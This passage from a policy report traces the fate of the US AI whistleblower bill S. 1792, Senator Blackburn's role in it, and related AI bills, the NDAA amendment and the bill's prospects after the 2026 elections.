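On 19 December 2025, Blackburn published a summary of her own proposal for regulating AI, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Its purpose was to write into law an executive order in which Trump had called for a single national rulebook, according to her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On 18 March 2026, she released a discussion draft for comment before formal introduction (*Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

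In July 2025 she had defended the right of states to write their own AI laws, but now she proposed to replace what she called a patchwork of them. The two positions can be reconciled, because she had always said that states should act until Congress did. The draft includes both the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act. It is close to the deal that she and Cruz failed to reach, because it puts federal protections and limits on states in the same bill.

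The draft would also create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and an Energy Department program to evaluate advanced AI. The evaluations would include scenarios in which people lose control of a system. Those provisions helped her win over groups concerned with AI safety. Her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* lists Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had criticized her deal with Cruz, among the supporters. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance favors a single national standard, but its *TPA Urges National AI Standard Without Red Tape* (2026) called the 291-page draft heavy-handed and at odds with Trump's own policy.

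The Energy Department program brought Blackburn closer to the concerns behind S. 1792 than anything she had said in 2025. Loss of control is a danger that an engineer might foresee before any law forbids it. Whistleblowing also complements government testing, since an employee may know about a result that the company has kept from government testers.

Even so, the technology page of Blackburn's office does not mention whistleblowers when it describes the act. This is weak evidence about the draft, because the description is only two paragraphs long. It names the two earlier bills that Blackburn had introduced herself, whereas Grassley introduced S. 1792.

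The act's effect on state whistleblower laws would depend on which laws its preemption clause overrides. A clause aimed at the safety rules in California's SB 53 might leave that law's employee protections in place. A broader clause covering any state law directed at AI developers could remove both the safety rules and the employee protections. California's AI employees would then have less protection than before, unless Congress had passed S. 1792 or a similar bill. Blackburn's office has not addressed this in its account of the act.

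### A consistent position or a low-cost signature

The evidence that Blackburn's position is consistent predates S. 1792. She and Blumenthal introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022 after reporting by the Wall Street Journal and five subcommittee hearings, according to her office's *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage*. The Journal had drawn on documents from Haugen. Since then, Blackburn has repeatedly accused technology companies of hiding what they know about their products, and whistleblowers have supplied much of her evidence. A bill that protects whistleblowers is consistent with that work, although it would not cover disclosures to a newspaper, such as Haugen's to the Journal.

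The bill also fits her politics. She presents herself as an opponent of Big Tech and a supporter of Trump's AI policy, and she can support a bill that does little more than forbid retaliation without giving up either position.

However, Blackburn seems to have done little for the bill. For the causes she cares about most, she holds hearings, writes to chief executives and publicizes each step. Her office still advertises that *Time* magazine named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI for her fight against the moratorium. It gave S. 1792 none of this attention in the material it published in June 2025 or in its later account of her record. When supporters tried to attach similar protections to the annual defense bill in June 2026, Sayidali and colleagues named only Grassley and Coons as the senators who introduced the amendment.

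Similarly, none of the 25 titles that Capitol Releases lists for her office's releases between 21 July and 14 October 2026 mentions AI or whistleblowers. Three concern technology companies and children: the Commerce Committee's approval of the Kids Online Safety Act, a complaint to TikTok about safety features, and a $17 billion settlement by Meta. She was also running for governor of Tennessee, which may explain some of the silence on AI, though she continued to pursue child safety during the campaign.

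Both explanations can be true. Blackburn had worked with whistleblowers for years, so she is unlikely to have signed a bill she knew or cared nothing about. But she made no visible effort on S. 1792 afterwards, so it is equally unlikely to have been one of her priorities. She probably agreed with the bill and was content to let Grassley lead on it, which would have been sensible even for a committed supporter because he had spent decades on whistleblower law.

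## The bill in Congress, June 2025 to December 2026

S. 1792 appears not to have advanced since the day Grassley introduced it. As of 5 June 2026, LegisLetter listed only one action, the referral to the HELP Committee, and no senator had debated the bill on the floor. In July a tracking page still listed it as in committee, and there is no sign of a hearing or vote since. By then two larger measures, the annual defense bill and a broad AI bill drafted in the House, also contained whistleblower protections for AI workers.

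### In the HELP Committee

In June 2025, 22 organizations wrote to Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the HELP Committee, to support the bill. Senator Chuck Grassley's office published the list of signatories. Of the six groups that had endorsed the bill at its launch, all but the Center for AI Policy signed. The other 17 signatories included labor groups such as the National Employment Law Project, consumer advocates such as the National Consumers League, and several organizations of young people.

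The groups argued that employees had usually warned about the risks of new technology before regulators did, and that the conduct they reported was often "dangerous but not yet illegal". Their examples included engineers who exposed AI models released without proper safeguards, and former staff who revealed data on digital harm to young people. Blackburn had relied on insiders of the second kind in her work on child safety.

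Cassidy's support matters because a committee's chairman largely decides which bills get a hearing and which go to markup, the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on it. A chairman can stop a bill by leaving it off the agenda, without having to explain why. Cassidy seems to have given no public reason for the delay.

The committee's other members have put little visible pressure on the chairman. LegisLetter lists only one cosponsor among the 23 members, a Republican, who is apparently Josh Hawley. If a chairman refuses to call a meeting, Senate rules allow a majority of the committee to call it, which would take 12 members here.

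More cosponsors might not have helped S. 1792. Among the House labor bills that LegisLetter tracks, a paid-leave bill with 201 cosponsors had not moved past referral, while two bills with 31 and 23 cosponsors had cleared their committee by February 2026. A Democrat introduced the paid-leave bill, and Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, introduced the other two. Because Republicans held the House majority, the sponsor's party probably mattered more than the number of cosponsors. S. 1792 has a senior Republican sponsor, so partisanship is a less convincing explanation for its delay.

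There is little evidence that the industry blocked the bill either. LegisLetter lists eight lobbying filings on it, all from BSA, a trade association for software companies. The number of filings doesn't show whether BSA supported or opposed the bill.

The bill has gained one cosponsor since its introduction. LegisLetter's summary does not name the sixth cosponsor, but its counts by party and state point to a Michigan Democrat, either Gary Peters or Elissa Slotkin. The page also reported 258 days without a new cosponsor, so the senator probably joined in September or October 2025.

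The House companion bill, H.R. 3460, shows no sign of progress in the Committee on Education and Workforce. A year later, its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, wrote a new whistleblower section into another bill, which suggests he did not expect H.R. 3460 to pass on its own.

### The amendment to the defense bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than six decades, so lawmakers try to attach other measures to it, especially ones stuck in committee. On 24 June 2026 Grassley filed an amendment to the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027, S. 4784, with Chris Coons the only other senator listed on it. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the whistleblower protections their best chance of reaching a vote.

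The Congressional Record (2026) does not list Blackburn on Grassley's amendment, number 6115. But it lists her on at least seven other amendments to the defense bill that day, two of her own and five led by Democrats, including one filed only by her and Coons.

The absence of Blackburn's name from the amendment is only weak evidence of indifference. The names of the other original cosponsors of S. 1792, Klobuchar, Hawley and Schatz, were missing too, so Grassley and Coons may not have asked anyone else to sign. Senators can also add their names after an amendment is filed.

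The defense amendment seems to differ little from S. 1792. Sayidali and colleagues call the protections "nearly identical". They say the amendment improves on the federal standard by covering contractors as well as employees, but S. 1792 already covers both. Supporters of the original bill would have had little reason to object to the amendment's substance.

The Record notes that the amendment was "ordered to lie on the table", which here means that a senator could call it up during debate, not that the Senate rejected it. More than 230 other amendments filed the same day were also available. Most amendments to a defense bill never get a separate vote. The bill's managers gather the uncontroversial ones into a package and adopt them together.

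On 14 July, Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill from advancing because they objected to the Trump administration's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). This delayed any vote on the whistleblower amendment.

The House passed its own version, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. The full Senate had evidently not passed a bill by then, so it could not have adopted Grassley's amendment as part of one.

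The amendment still had a chance. In several recent years, leaders of the two armed services committees have negotiated a final defense bill without waiting for the Senate to pass its own version. They can include a provision that neither chamber has voted on separately, but they usually consult the leaders of another committee when a provision falls within its jurisdiction. Cassidy could have a say over the whistleblower protections here too.

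There is no public confirmation that the negotiators had accepted or dropped the protections by early December 2026. If the final defense bill leaves them out, the amendment will lapse with the 119th Congress.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Obernolte offered another proposal with whistleblower protections, the Great American AI Act, which he drafted with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Like Blackburn's own AI proposal, it is a discussion draft. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Representative Obernolte's office, 2026) puts these protections in the same part of the bill as new safety duties for AI developers.

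The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Representative Obernolte's office, describes protections with remedies similar to those in S. 1792, but they cover a narrower range of worker reports.

| | S. 1792 | Great American AI Act, as summarized |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees and independent contractors |
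| Employers | Anyone in commerce who pays the worker | AI companies |
| Reports of lawbreaking | Any breach of federal law connected with AI | Violations of federal AI law |
| Reports of dangers that break no law | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Not mentioned |
| Reports of security lapses that break no law | Protected if state-of-the-art AI could be stolen or otherwise acquired | Not mentioned |
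| Main remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs | The same |

The missing category is dangers that are not yet illegal, which the Right to Warn signatories cared about most. The draft partly makes up for this by imposing new legal requirements on companies. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and comply with a safety framework covering catastrophic risks and the security of their models. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

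An employee of a large developer could therefore report that the company had ignored its own framework and be protected for doing so. Luskin wanted to add this protection to S. 1792.

The House draft would give less protection to the engineer in the earlier example, whose managers release a model that gives detailed help with attacks on water systems. S. 1792 would protect her report to Congress, but under the House draft she would first have to identify a rule the company had broken. If the company's framework allowed the release, or the company was too small to need a framework, she might have no protection.

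She would have a better claim if the company had lied about its tests. The draft would require developers of frontier models, including smaller ones, to publish their risk assessments and safety measures when they release a new model. A false account might break that rule.

For three years after enactment, the draft would also override state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models. It would leave in place general laws and laws on how people use or deploy AI. California's general whistleblower statute should therefore remain in force, but the special protections in SB 53 are less certain to, because they apply only to developers of the largest models. If those protections were overridden, California workers would lose the right to report some catastrophic dangers that break no law, and the House draft would not clearly replace that right.

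Obernolte had sponsored the broader protections in H.R. 3460, and he does not explain in his summary why the new section is narrower. He may have thought that the new safety duties reduced the need for a separate rule about dangers, or that a narrower section would be easier to include in a compromise. The House draft would not fully replace the bill that Blackburn cosponsored.

### AI bills in the autumn of 2026

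In July a bipartisan group in the House introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the bill would require audits and transparency reports from developers of frontier models. Those provisions come from the same part of the draft as the whistleblower section, but it is unclear whether the sponsors included that section. It is also unclear whether any of the autumn's other proposals for frontier AI contained protections like those in S. 1792.

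Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September. At the end of that month, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the election.

In September, Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Such attempts usually rely on unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without committee action or a recorded vote if no senator objects. Grassley could try to fast-track S. 1792 the same way, but a single senator could stop him.

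The news that month strengthened the case for the bill. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that his company and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Lau and colleagues also cite a New York Times report on OpenAI, where staff had warned that the company supervised its model tests too loosely. According to the newspaper, executives brushed the warnings aside to avoid delaying releases.

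S. 1792 would not protect a post on social media like Coxon's, but it could protect the warnings to OpenAI's managers.

The White House preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord that committed the companies to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams and independent auditors. The auditors might give worried employees someone else to talk to, but a voluntary accord cannot give a fired worker the right to go to the Department of Labor or to court, as S. 1792 would.

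### The elections and the end of the 119th Congress

Two of the bill's original cosponsors won governorships in November 2026, Blackburn in Tennessee and Klobuchar in Minnesota. Blackburn is due to leave the Senate in January 2027, and Klobuchar must also give up her seat. If the unnamed cosponsor is Peters, the bill will lose a third supporter, since he did not run for re-election.

Blackburn and Hawley are the bill's only Republican cosponsors. Her successor will not inherit her cosponsorship, so once she leaves, Hawley and the bill's sponsor, Grassley, will be the only Republicans in the Senate who have signed on to it.

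The final defense bill is the most plausible way for the protections to pass before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, because Congress expects to finish that bill and has little time for separate ones.

After that, a senator will have to reintroduce the bill under a new number, and every cosponsor will have to sign on again. The Senate will refer it to a committee, most likely HELP again if the text still concerns employment. A House member will have to introduce a new companion bill, unless the House waits for the Senate to pass its version. In the Senate, a contested bill usually needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

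Democrats will control both chambers, so Cassidy will no longer chair the HELP Committee and Grassley will no longer chair the Judiciary Committee, though Grassley can still introduce bills. The change could help the bill, because Democrats have supplied half of its original Senate sponsors and most of its cosponsors. But a new HELP chairman would have many other labor bills to choose from, including several that Democrats have wanted for years.

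The bill would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" in September, although he signed the accord with the companies later that month. He does not appear to have taken a public position on S. 1792. Republican support would therefore remain valuable, and the sponsors would need at least one new Republican to replace Blackburn to restore the original balance between the parties.

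If the sponsors reintroduce the bill, they could also close the three gaps that Sayidali and colleagues identified, but each addition would place more obligations on companies and could reduce Republican support.
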